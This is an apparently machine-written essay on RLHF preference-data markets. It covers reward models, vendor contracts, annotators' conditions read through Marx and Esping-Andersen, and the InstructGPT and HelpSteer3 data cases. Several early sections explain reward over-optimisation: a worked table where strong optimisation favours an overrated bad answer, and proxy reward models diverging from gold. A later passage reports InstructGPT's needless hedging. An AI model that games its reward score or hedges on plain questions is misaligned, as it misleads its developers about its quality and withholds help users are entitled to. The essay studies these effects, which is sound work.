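# Commodified human judgement in RLHF data markets: what Marxist accounts predict about annotators' work and the quality of preference data

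## How paid comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of what the models write. A person, called an annotator, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these choices, fit a second model, called a reward model, that predicts them, and then adjust the chatbot until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, date the method's use in ChatGPT and Claude to 2022 and describe the annotators as typically crowdsourced workers.

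Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or kind answer. It is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert, a researcher who once commissioned such data at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result that shows how large the gains can be. Human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to one with 175 billion that had not gone through comparable training.

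### One comparison, from prompt to chatbot

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." The developer's current model writes two answers. Answer A compares light to waves bumping into pebbles. Answer B is longer and correct, but uses the term "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it. Developers want both answers to come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on another model's answers are less useful.

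The annotator sees two answers side by side and chooses between them. Anthropic's early interface offered an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. If the annotator marks a mild preference for A, developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the fact that A was chosen and B rejected. That record, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is a preference label. It shows only that the annotator preferred A to B on this occasion, so both answers might be poor or both excellent.

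A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To fit it to the labels, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and they take it from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives the version used in RLHF. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

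The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model initially gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would yield the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

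Training compares the prediction with the label and applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Our annotator chose A, so the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, and the training step slightly widens the gap between the scores for A and B. Had the annotator chosen B, the penalty would have been −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and a much stronger correction would have pushed the scores towards each other. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where they best reproduce the annotators' choices overall, including on pairs on which people disagree.

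Annotators take no part in the last stage, in which the chatbot writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A person could not score answers that quickly, which is why Lodoen and Orchard describe the reward model as a way of automating human judgement. Developers usually also subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

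Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this sequence assumes that annotators have a preference about the answers in front of them, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree.

### Why optimisation enlarges errors

A reward model that is right about most answers can still produce a bad chatbot. Training favors answers that score high, whether they are good or just overrated by the reward model. The more strongly training optimizes for the score, the more overrated answers the chatbot gives, even if they were very rare at the start.

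*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature. If we assume, to complete the example, that the irrelevant feature is worth 1 in the third answer and 0 in the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

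RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The smaller λ is, the more strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

| Training pressure | Share of the worst answer | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

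Moderate training helps because the reward model correctly ranks the first answer above the second, and those two make up nearly everything the chatbot writes. Strong training shifts the chatbot to the third answer. The average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer watching only the score would see steady progress.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured it using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, because human labels were too expensive for the number of runs needed. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels and optimised against it. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold model's score rose, peaked and fell. Since the gold model both supplied the labels and set the standard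 of quality, human carelessness or disagreement cannot account for the gap; the proxy's imperfect copying of the gold model was enough to produce it.

Human labels add a further source of error. Random mistakes fall equally in both directions, so their effect shrinks when developers fit a reward model to many labels. But collecting more labels from annotators who share a bias, such as the familiar preference for long answers, only reinforces that bias in the reward model. The bias becomes part of the score, and optimisation then acts on it as it did on the irrelevant feature in the table. Lambert writes that the result can be a chatbot whose answers are wordy and confident without being more helpful.

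Errors that annotators share are also hard to detect from the preference data alone. Lambert recounts a test in which Anthropic's researchers split a set of preference labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a chatbot against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test can reveal errors specific to one reward model, but not a bias shared by the annotators, because both halves of the data would contain it.

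As the chatbot changes, it writes answers unlike any that annotators have judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Developers can collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement. Developers who want to keep optimising the chatbot therefore have a reason to keep buying comparisons.

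### Who sells what to whom

Annotators usually work through a platform or vendor and have no dealings with the company whose model is being trained. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes two kinds of intermediary. On general marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, clients post tasks at a set price and workers accept them. Specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit annotators themselves, sometimes through a subsidiary with another name, and supply the labels to clients. Privacy International lists OpenAI as a customer of Scale and Microsoft as a customer of Surge. The business grew quickly, and Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* quotes a Forbes report that put Scale's annualised revenue at $750 million in late 2023, with defence work small compared with commercial sales.

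The vendor first buys annotators' time or completed tasks. Hourly pay is common. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Other projects pay by the task, sometimes with a time limit on each one. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes one such project, Marlin, which the vendor Snorkel AI runs for Anthropic with about 1,000 software engineers. Two of them said they earned $280 per task, and that a task took roughly an hour, sometimes longer when Snorkel's reviewers sent the work back. The engineer picks a code repository from a list, writes a request for a change to it, receives two versions of the code from two models, and chooses between them.

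At the second link, the developer buys a dataset. Lambert describes a smallish contract as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer and vendor use the early batches to agree on what counts as a good label, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. The data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week, but it may not be. Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on labels they never use in a final model, and he reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

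Vendors pay annotators by the hour or task and sell developers batches of labelled pairs. Their profit is the difference between the two prices, minus their other costs. Developers want a better chatbot, but neither contract ties payment to how much the chatbot improves. A batch's value becomes clear only after someone trains a model on it, and by then the annotators may have moved on to other work.

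Once the contract is in place, the developer and vendor agree on a document that tells annotators what to reward and how to settle awkward cases. Such documents can run to many pages and normally stay private; OpenAI's instructions from 2022 are a rare public example. The developer decides how much these documents prescribe. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Anthropic gave its crowdworkers the words "helpful" and "harmless" and let them interpret both. That same year, DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer had broken particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. On Marlin, Snorkel supplied the annotators' guidelines. A preference label thus depends on both the annotator's judgement and instructions someone else wrote, in proportions that vary by project.

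### Human labels beside tests, rubrics and AI judges

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, and for some tasks they are not the best one. If a program can check the result, by running tests on code or comparing the answer to a sum with the correct one, developers can use the outcome directly as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends these checks wherever possible because they cost almost nothing, return the same score every time, and are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, as the guide acknowledges; a program can't establish, for example, that an explanation suits a ten-year-old.

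For such tasks, many developers have turned to rubrics, written lists of criteria that another AI model, the judge, uses to score each answer. Rubrics extend training beyond checkable tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which single AI judges showed substantial bias towards answers in a certain position or of a certain length.

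Rubrics have not made preference labels redundant, partly because somebody has to establish what a good rubric is. Both *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and reward both models when the resulting judgements match stored pairwise preferences. Human choices therefore still determine what counts as success, though less directly.

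People also weigh criteria in ways that a rubric doesn't specify. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with AI systems that operate a computer and must repair the damage after something goes wrong. Annotators and an AI judge can use the same rubric for a good repair plan, yet the annotators may weight its criteria differently depending on the situation. A reward model trained on their choices can learn that weighting without anyone writing it down. Human labels are also used to evaluate reward models. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that, of the measures compared, a reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted the outcome of RLHF.

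Developers can use RLHF without buying new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has an RLHF stage that uses no new annotation. It takes its scores from a reward model that others had already released, and it takes prompts from an older set of human comparisons but ignores the choices. Lambert says that many new teams do something similar to avoid the cost and trouble of collecting data from scratch.

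The largest developers still pay for comparisons. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Marlin shows that it pays for comparisons even in code, the standard example of checkable work. Tests can show that a change runs, but one contractor told Business Insider that the aim was simpler code that is easier to maintain, and Anthropic was still paying engineers to choose between two versions for that purpose.

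There is no public figure for how much of a current chatbot's training relies on such choices. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the data for its Claude 4 models came from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in, as well as from Anthropic itself, which generated some of it. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data across the latest models is unknown.

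## What Marx and Esping-Andersen say about selling labour

Annotators sell their labour to a vendor, and the vendor sells the resulting preference data to a developer, who uses it to train a reward model. The German economist and philosopher Karl Marx covered both kinds of sale in *Capital Volume One* (1867), with a theory of what people exchange when they trade goods and what a worker gives up for a wage. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen asked how well people can live when they cannot or do not sell their labour. Neither wrote about anything like annotation, and neither was much concerned in these works with the quality of the goods produced, so applying their ideas to preference data takes a good deal of inference.

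### The label as a commodity

In business, a commodity is a product that is the same whoever sells it, like crude oil of a given grade. Marx uses the word more broadly, for any useful product that reaches its user through exchange. Air is useful, but it is not a commodity because nobody makes it. The corn that a medieval peasant owed his lord took work and fed people, but it was not a commodity because the peasant did not trade it for anything.

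A preference label passes this test when a vendor sells it. Its usefulness, or use-value, is the small correction it makes to a reward model's scores, which only the developer can use. If the developer's own staff made the same comparison, the label would be just as useful, but it would not be a commodity in this sense because nobody would have sold it.

Goods trade in fairly regular proportions, such as a certain amount of corn for a certain amount of iron. Marx argues that two unlike things can be equal in exchange only if they share some property, and that apart from their uses, all they share is that people worked to make them. The work that counts is "socially necessary labour time", the time that a worker of average skill needs under the normal conditions of the day, so cloth is not worth more because a slow weaver made it. When power-looms roughly halved the labour needed to turn yarn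 into cloth, hand-loom weavers took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour and their cloth lost half its value.

Marx calls tailoring and weaving concrete labour when he considers them as different activities with different products. When he considers them as sources of value, he calls them abstract labour, which differs only in how many hours of human brain, nerve and muscle are spent. Skilled work counts as a multiple of simple work.

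Judging an explanation of why the sky is blue and judging a change to a program are different concrete labours, but a vendor prices both in dollars. Pricing two labels alike is different from treating them as the same information, so a reward model doesn't run on abstract labour just because it counts every label equally, whoever gave it. In Marx's example, the coat and the linen can be equal in value while remaining different goods, and people trade them only because their uses differ. Similarly, a developer can pay the same price for two annotators' labels, record who gave which, and learn from the disagreement. The differences between annotators are lost later, when the developer fits a single score to everyone's choices.

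An older idea, from Hegel, fits that step better. Pasquinelli recounts in *Vectors for Workers* that Hegel saw the machine as abstract labour in material form, with the abstraction coming from the division of labour. Marx criticised this view, but a reward model does look rather like Hegel's machine, because people perform the same small judgement over and over and a device then performs it without them.

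### Why copying is a problem for the theory

Copying a preference dataset takes no more annotation, whereas a second bolt of linen takes as much weaving as the first. If a dataset holds 50,000 comparisons and each took six minutes, annotating it took 5,000 hours, but anyone with the file can copy it in seconds.

In *More on Exploitation and the Labour Theory of Value*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1983) shows how awkward this is. Under what he calls the strict doctrine, which he takes to be the labour theory of value proper, a commodity's value depends only on how much labour people would need now to produce something just like it, and not on anything in its past. By that measure, the dataset loses nearly all its value once the file exists. Marx imagined a similar case in which people could turn carbon into diamonds with little labour, and said diamonds might then become worth less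 than bricks.

Yet developers pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a batch, partly because they want comparisons of answers that their current model wrote, which don't exist until annotators make them, rather than copies of existing data. For a batch made to order, the labour now necessary is the whole labour of annotation, so the theory holds up reasonably well. It also gives the right result for released data, which developers such as Rufus-Air's can reuse for free.

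Marx's theory of value is harder to apply to stored data that a company keeps secret. The owner can charge for such data because it controls who may copy it, and the price reflects that control much more than hours of work. The theory therefore applies best to fresh labels, and even there it explains what they cost to make but not how useful they are to a model.

### What the annotator sells

Later in *Capital*, Marx distinguishes work from the capacity to work. He calls this capacity labour-power and defines it as all the mental and physical abilities a person uses to make something useful. He compares the distinction to the difference between being able to digest and digesting. A wage worker sells the capacity to work for a limited period, and the employer then has to turn that capacity into work.

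No one can buy labour-power unless workers are legally free to sell it and have nothing else to sell. A worker who wanted to sell boots instead would need leather, and enough to live on until the boots sold.

Annotators paid by the hour plainly sell labour-power. By Marx's test, so do those paid per task, because they do not own the prompts, the answers or the platform, and cannot make labels first and look for a buyer afterwards. Their pay may look like the price of a product, the label, but it is a way of measuring labour-power, as Marx argues in his later chapter on piece wages.

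For Marx, the value of labour-power equals the labour needed to produce what the worker lives on. In his example, those goods take six hours to make, which is half of the working day, and the employer keeps what the worker produces in the other half. Marx calls this excess surplus value and regards it as the source of profit. The cost of living varies with climate and custom, so the value of labour-power differs between countries, and training adds to that value. Workers also give their employer credit, because they work before they are paid. An annotator who is paid only after a reviewer accepts the task also gives credit, and risks not being paid if the reviewer rejects it.

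Marx had described the experience of such work more than twenty years earlier, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, where he argues that workers are estranged, or alienated, in four ways. Their product belongs to someone else and becomes a power independent of them. They work to earn a living and get no satisfaction from the work itself. They lose the free, conscious activity that he considers distinctively human, and they become estranged from one another.

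Annotation closely fits parts of this account. Annotators' labels help build a system that may later do the judging. Their work is to say what they prefer, but often under instructions about what to prefer, so they choose by a company's standard. This does not imply that the labels are poor. Marx expected that good products and damaged workers could go together, writing in the same manuscript that "the better formed his product, the more deformed becomes the worker".

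### Dependence on the market

In *Capital*, Marx writes that workers who sold their whole capacity to work once and for all would turn themselves from owners of a commodity into commodities, as slaves. Wage-workers sell that capacity only for a time, so they remain its owners. Marx is less careful in the early manuscript, where he says that the worker sinks to the level of a commodity. That passage gives some support to people who sometimes summarise all this by saying that selling labour turns a person into an object.

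Esping-Andersen draws on Marx and on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who in *The Great Transformation* (1944) called labour, land and money fictitious commodities, because markets trade them although nobody produces them for sale. Marx works out the value of labour-power as he would for any other commodity, but Polanyi thinks it is a mistake to treat labour this way, and that a society that did so completely would destroy it. His historical example is Speenhamland, a system of income support in England that reduced the pressure on landless workers to move to the mill towns. The new Poor Laws replaced it in 1834 and made these workers' survival depend on finding someone to hire them.

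From then on, in Esping-Andersen's words, workers had to "behave as a commodity in order to survive". A manufacturer can keep washing-machines off the market until the price improves, but a worker with nothing else to live on has to take what is on offer fairly soon. Workers in that position are replaceable, easily made redundant and atomised, meaning that each competes alone and they find it hard to act together.

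Esping-Andersen calls the opposite condition decommodification, the extent to which people can keep up a socially acceptable standard of living without taking part in the market. He insists that it is a matter of degree and doubts that the pure commodity-worker ever existed. To compare countries, he scored their pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment insurance in 1980 on criteria such as how hard it was to qualify, how long payments lasted and how much of a normal income they replaced. Spending alone would not measure decommodification, because an expensive programme can still push people back to work quickly.

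Esping-Andersen also gives an example of why the wage is a poor guide to what workers live on. In the 1970s an American textile company opened a plant in Haiti, offered slightly more than the going rate and could choose from thousands of applicants. The plant closed within months. Workers expected the boss to repair a mother's burnt house or pay for a child's treatment, but the managers had considered only the wage. Esping-Andersen does not present this paternalistic protection as a model, but the workers relied on it as well as their wages.

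Esping-Andersen distinguishes benefits for people who can prove need, benefits earned through work and contributions, and benefits for every citizen or long-term resident. An annotator who moves between short contracts may have little claim to work-based benefits, even after years of annotating, while a universal benefit would not depend on the contract. Esping-Andersen is concerned with people's security and has no theory of how it affects the quality of what they make.

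### Six predictions

The following predictions are inferences from the two theories, and they differ in how closely they follow.

1. **Pay falls where annotators are easily replaced.** Workers without other support compete, and for Esping-Andersen fiercer competition means a lower price. Marx ties pay to the cost of living, so a vendor that can recruit anywhere should pay differently in different countries for the same comparison, and should look for annotators where living is cheap.

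2. **Vendors squeeze the time spent on each judgement.** A vendor that has bought an hour gains from every extra label it can get out of that hour. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, call a faster pace within the same working day intensive exploitation. Their subject is labour process theory, the Marxist study of how managers turn hired capacity into work.

3. **Buyers make differing judgements interchangeable.** This is the extension of abstract labour to information. It is the loosest of the six, since equal prices do not require a developer to ignore who said what.

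4. **Annotators who cannot afford to lose work give the expected answer.** Disagreeing with a guideline or a reviewer puts the next task at risk, and people with no other income can least afford that. The annotator's guess about what the vendor wants then takes the place of a judgement.

5. **Sellers and buyers substitute something cheaper for human judgement.** An annotator can paste in a chatbot's verdict, and a developer can replace annotators with an AI judge. Marx's discussions of adulterated goods and of machinery give nineteenth-century precedents for both.

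6. **Security of income matters more than the hourly rate.** Compare an annotator on $20 an hour with months of guaranteed work and sick pay to one on $60 an hour whose project may end tonight. If Esping-Andersen is right about dependence, the first should be readier to refuse a bad task or contest a rejection. A high rate lets people save, of course, so a fair test has to take savings and other income into account.

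Predictions 1, 2 and 5 also follow from ordinary economics, because competing firms try to cut costs. Finding low pay or tight time limits would therefore do little to favour Marx over his critics. Predictions 4 and 6 are more distinctive because they link behaviour to what annotators would live on if the work stopped.

### From bad conditions to bad labels

None of the six says that the labels will be bad. Marx assumes that they will not be, since he measures value by the labour needed to make a thing of normal quality. He comes closest to linking pay with quality when he says that workers whose pay covers only the physical minimum can maintain their labour-power only in a crippled state. A tired and hungry annotator presumably judges worse. But a buyer who could see the difference would pay less for those labels or reject them, which would give the vendor a reason to pay for rest.

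Each prediction is open to the same objection, that the condition it describes need not make the labels worse. Poorly paid people often do careful work. Haste reduces accuracy only on comparisons that need more time. Treating labels as interchangeable does little harm if the disagreements among annotators are random error, which averages out. A cheaper substitute is worth using if its judgements are as good. Insecurity could even improve the labels by making annotators afraid of mistakes.

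Whether the expected answer is a bad one depends on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes one possible role as extension, in which annotators extend the designers' judgement of what the outputs should be. Annotators in that role who set private opinions aside and apply the guideline are doing the job properly. But the developer would be wrong to treat the resulting labels as evidence of what people in general think.

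These conditions would lead to bad labels only if buyers cannot easily see quality. This is plausible for preference data, because a label is a single choice and often has no right answer to check it against. Vendors can measure the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators give the same label to the same comparison. Suppose that for each comparison in a batch, 73% of careful annotators would prefer one of the two answers. Two careful annotators will then agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Somebody clicking at random will agree with a careful annotator 50% of the time. Telling a careful annotator from a random one with reasonable confidence takes around 90 twice-labelled comparisons per annotator.

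A worse defect of the agreement rate is that an annotator who ignores the question and always picks what most people would pick will agree with a careful colleague 73% of the time, more often than careful colleagues agree with one another. A vendor that keeps or drops annotators by agreement rate therefore gives them a reason to behave as prediction 4 describes. Golden questions, which are test items with a known answer, will catch annotators who click at random but not those who guess the popular answer, because the popular answer to a clear question is usually the correct one.

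### Rival explanations

Bad labels can also arise for reasons that have little to do with how much annotators depend on the market.

If careful reading is tiring and the buyer cannot observe it, annotators will do less of it, whether they are rich or poor. This problem of hidden effort is close to Marx's idea. Qin and Cheon trace managers' constant need for control to the gap between the labour-power that employers buy and the work that production requires. An economist, though, would expect a well-designed bonus to close much of that gap, and would not expect ownership of the platform to matter after that.

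A second possibility is that people have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues pointed out that RLHF assumes they do, but someone comparing two adequate explanations may have no view until asked to choose. The choice may then depend on wording, order or mood, and even secure, well-paid and conscientious annotators would produce the same noise.

The estimator, the statistical procedure that turns labels into scores, may also be at fault. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators want short explanations, 40 want thorough ones, and all answer honestly. The formula for fitting scores puts the short answer ahead by about 0.41, and strong optimisation then gives everybody short answers. Every label was accurate, but the developer lost the other 40 annotators' preference while fitting the model.

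These explanations can all be true at once, but they suggest different remedies.

| Explanation | What should improve the data | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the next task | Secure income and freedom to refuse work | A different statistical model |
| Hidden effort | Checks, or bonuses for accuracy | Secure income by itself |
| No settled preference | Clearer questions, or an option to record no preference | Higher pay |
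| Design of the estimator | Refitting the same labels with a different model | Better working conditions |

### If the labour theory of value is wrong

According to Jacobin's *Karl Marx Was Right* (2022), most economists today and many committed Marxists reject the labour theory of value. Rejecting it undermines only those arguments above that rely on it.

Cohen argues that Marxists shift between two doctrines. The popular one is that labour creates value, so the work that went into a thing determines its worth. The strict one counts only the labour that would be needed to make it now. The two conflict whenever production methods change. Cohen thinks both are false, because the prices at which markets settle also depend on other circumstances, such as how labour-intensive an industry is compared with others.

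The strict doctrine also gives odd results as a measure of exploitation. Cohen imagines a worker who spends eight hours on a product that would now take twelve, because productivity has fallen, and who consumes goods that take nine hours to make. The worker gets back more labour than he gave and still counts as exploited. Annotation can reverse the example. Suppose an annotator works eight hours for pay that buys goods that take four hours to make, and a model then becomes able to produce equivalent labels with half an hour of human supervision. By the strict measure, the annotator has now taken three and a half hours of labour from the vendor, despite having worked twice as long as the goods took to make.

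Cohen bases the charge of exploitation on a simpler argument, which he calls the Plain Argument. Workers create the product, the product has value, and capitalists receive some of that value. Whether this is exploitation depends on whether it is fair that capitalists own the means of production and therefore have the stronger bargaining position. It makes no difference who or what creates the value. If desire created value, he argues, we would still not think that people who desired a thing had a claim to it. The same reasoning applies to preference data, where desires are part of the raw material. On this view, an annotator's claim comes from the work of comparing and recording, not from merely having a preference.

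*Marx and Cohen on Exploitation and the Labor Theory of Value*, the philosopher Nancy Holmstrom's reply to Cohen's original 1979 article, argues that he mistakes the subject of the theory, which is society's total product and how capitalists divide the surplus among themselves. In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx assumes for simplicity that the price of a single good equals its value, and he drops this assumption in the third. Competition evens out rates of profit between industries, so individual prices have to depart from values. Holmstrom defines exploitation as forced, unpaid surplus labour whose product the workers do not control, and thinks that only the value theory reveals it when the wage appears fair. She concedes that the Plain Argument shows some exploitation, but says it shows too little, because it accounts only for what capitalists personally consume and misses the drive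 to expand without limit.

Other Marxists have made related complaints. Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Marx Systematically Exploited by Burgis* accuses Cohen's followers of detaching exploitation from Marx's theory and treating it as unjust income distribution. Elson (1979), in *The Value Theory of Labour*, asks what Marx's theory of value is meant to explain. Her title reverses the usual "labour theory of value" to show that the theory's object is labour rather than price.

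If the theory is about the whole economy, as Holmstrom's defence holds, then a costly dataset that anyone could copy for free is not a counterexample to it. But then we also can't use the theory to predict what a dataset will cost or what will happen to one vendor's labels.

Most of the predictions do not need the labour theory. Predictions 4 and 6 rest on dependence. Prediction 1 requires only competition among replaceable people, though without the theory it loses Marx's reason for expecting pay to settle around the cost of living. Predictions 2 and 5 require only that vendors and developers profit from lower costs. Prediction 3 loses its basis, because it was derived from abstract labour. Buyers may still treat judgements as interchangeable, but the more likely reason is that they want one score and a simple contract, which is hard to distinguish from the rival explanation about the estimator.

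### What Marxists have written about data work

Marxist and related writing on data work is mostly about how the work affects the people who do it. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that platforms disguise productive work as casual activity, so that it goes unrecognised and underpaid. *Discipline and Label* (2024) describes labelled data as a commodity and the platform as the means of producing it, where work is split into the smallest possible parts and goes to the lowest possible bid. Sachenbacher, in *Data Workers' Inquiry*, reflects on a project in which data workers from 13 countries investigate their own conditions. The workers report wage theft, close monitoring and lasting mental harm, and Sachenbacher argues that a global pool of interchangeable workers holds wages down.

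These claims are about annotators' working conditions. A case against wage theft does not need to show that the labels were wrong, and trying to show this might weaken it, since the workers' claim would then seem to depend on the developer's interest in good data. As a result, though, this literature mostly does not address how working conditions affect the training signal.

Qin and Cheon describe Andrew Friedman's distinction between direct control, which leaves workers minimal discretion, and responsible autonomy, which gives them some leeway so that they will use their initiative for the firm. DeepMind's 2022 request for verdicts on particular rules is closer to direct control, while Anthropic's open-ended criteria, "helpful" and "harmless", are closer to responsible autonomy. The two arrangements produce different kinds of data as well as different kinds of job.

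Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers made a game of beating their piece-rate quotas and took satisfaction in winning. Annotators could make a similar game of the agreement rate, and the better they got at it, the more the data would record their guesses about other people's choices.

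## InstructGPT's contractors and the averaging of judgements

Prediction 3 was that buyers make differing judgements interchangeable. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT project used RLHF to make the company's language model GPT-3 better at following instructions. The project is a useful historical case because OpenAI published more about its annotators than developers usually do.

### Choosing and instructing forty people

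According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers checked how often the results matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average mark of six, though both limits were soft. A candidate whose tastes differed greatly from those of OpenAI's staff was therefore unlikely to produce any training data.

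Contractors who passed ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. This was a quick way to collect data, since ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI asked the contractors to work out what the user wanted and to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same answers differently in the two phases even if their preferences hadn't changed. Researchers answered questions about awkward cases in a shared chat room.

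Ouyang and colleagues write that the instructions, the employer and the fact that the work was "a paid job" all influenced the contractors' preferences, and that the model reflects the researchers' own preferences too. They don't claim to have captured human values in general.

Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey about their work. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair and eighteen that the task was enjoyable, which is hard to reconcile with Marx's account of alienated labour. But fewer than half the team replied, and the survey came from the people who gave them work.

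### How often annotators agreed

Two screened contractors gave the same verdict on a pair of outputs 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the contractors divided in the same proportions on every pair, that rate would imply an 84–16 split. A second group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, but these figures give no evidence that screening made annotators more alike.

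In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, on some 320 comparisons. This figure measures agreement between staff and annotators, so it should not be compared with InstructGPT's 72.6%. A better comparison is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which annotators and researchers agreed about 73% of the time.

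Some of that gap came from Anthropic's design, which left crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The researchers chose these workers for the quality of their writing, without testing for agreement, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

Anthropic's largest reward model learned from crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, presumably because fitting it to many labels cancelled some of the crowdworkers' random errors. Fitting could not cancel the errors they shared, such as often preferring answers with broken web links. Anthropic had not expected them to check facts closely.

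OpenAI's summary data give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement was random. Individual annotators agreed with the researchers' labels 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If each annotator had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time on every pair, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). Averaging therefore helped about half as much as it would have if all the disagreement had been random error. The shortfall could come from preferences that annotators shared, from some pairs being harder than others, or from the researchers' own inconsistency.

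Instructions can create shared errors too. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Contractors who rewarded those answers were following instructions, and closer agreement among the contractors would probably have made the hedging worse.

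### What had changed by 2025

NVIDIA's dataset HelpSteer3-Preference, among the best-documented recent preference datasets, contains about 40,000 comparisons. The paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce of more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, scientific and programming prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied them for prompts in languages other than English. Annotators of science prompts needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. So the buyer no longer treated all annotators as interchangeable, only those within the same pool.

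Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single annotator, to limit cost. NVIDIA paid for three to five per comparison. Each annotator gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained it in a sentence or two. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest together and averaged them. If those three were more than two points apart, it dropped the comparison.

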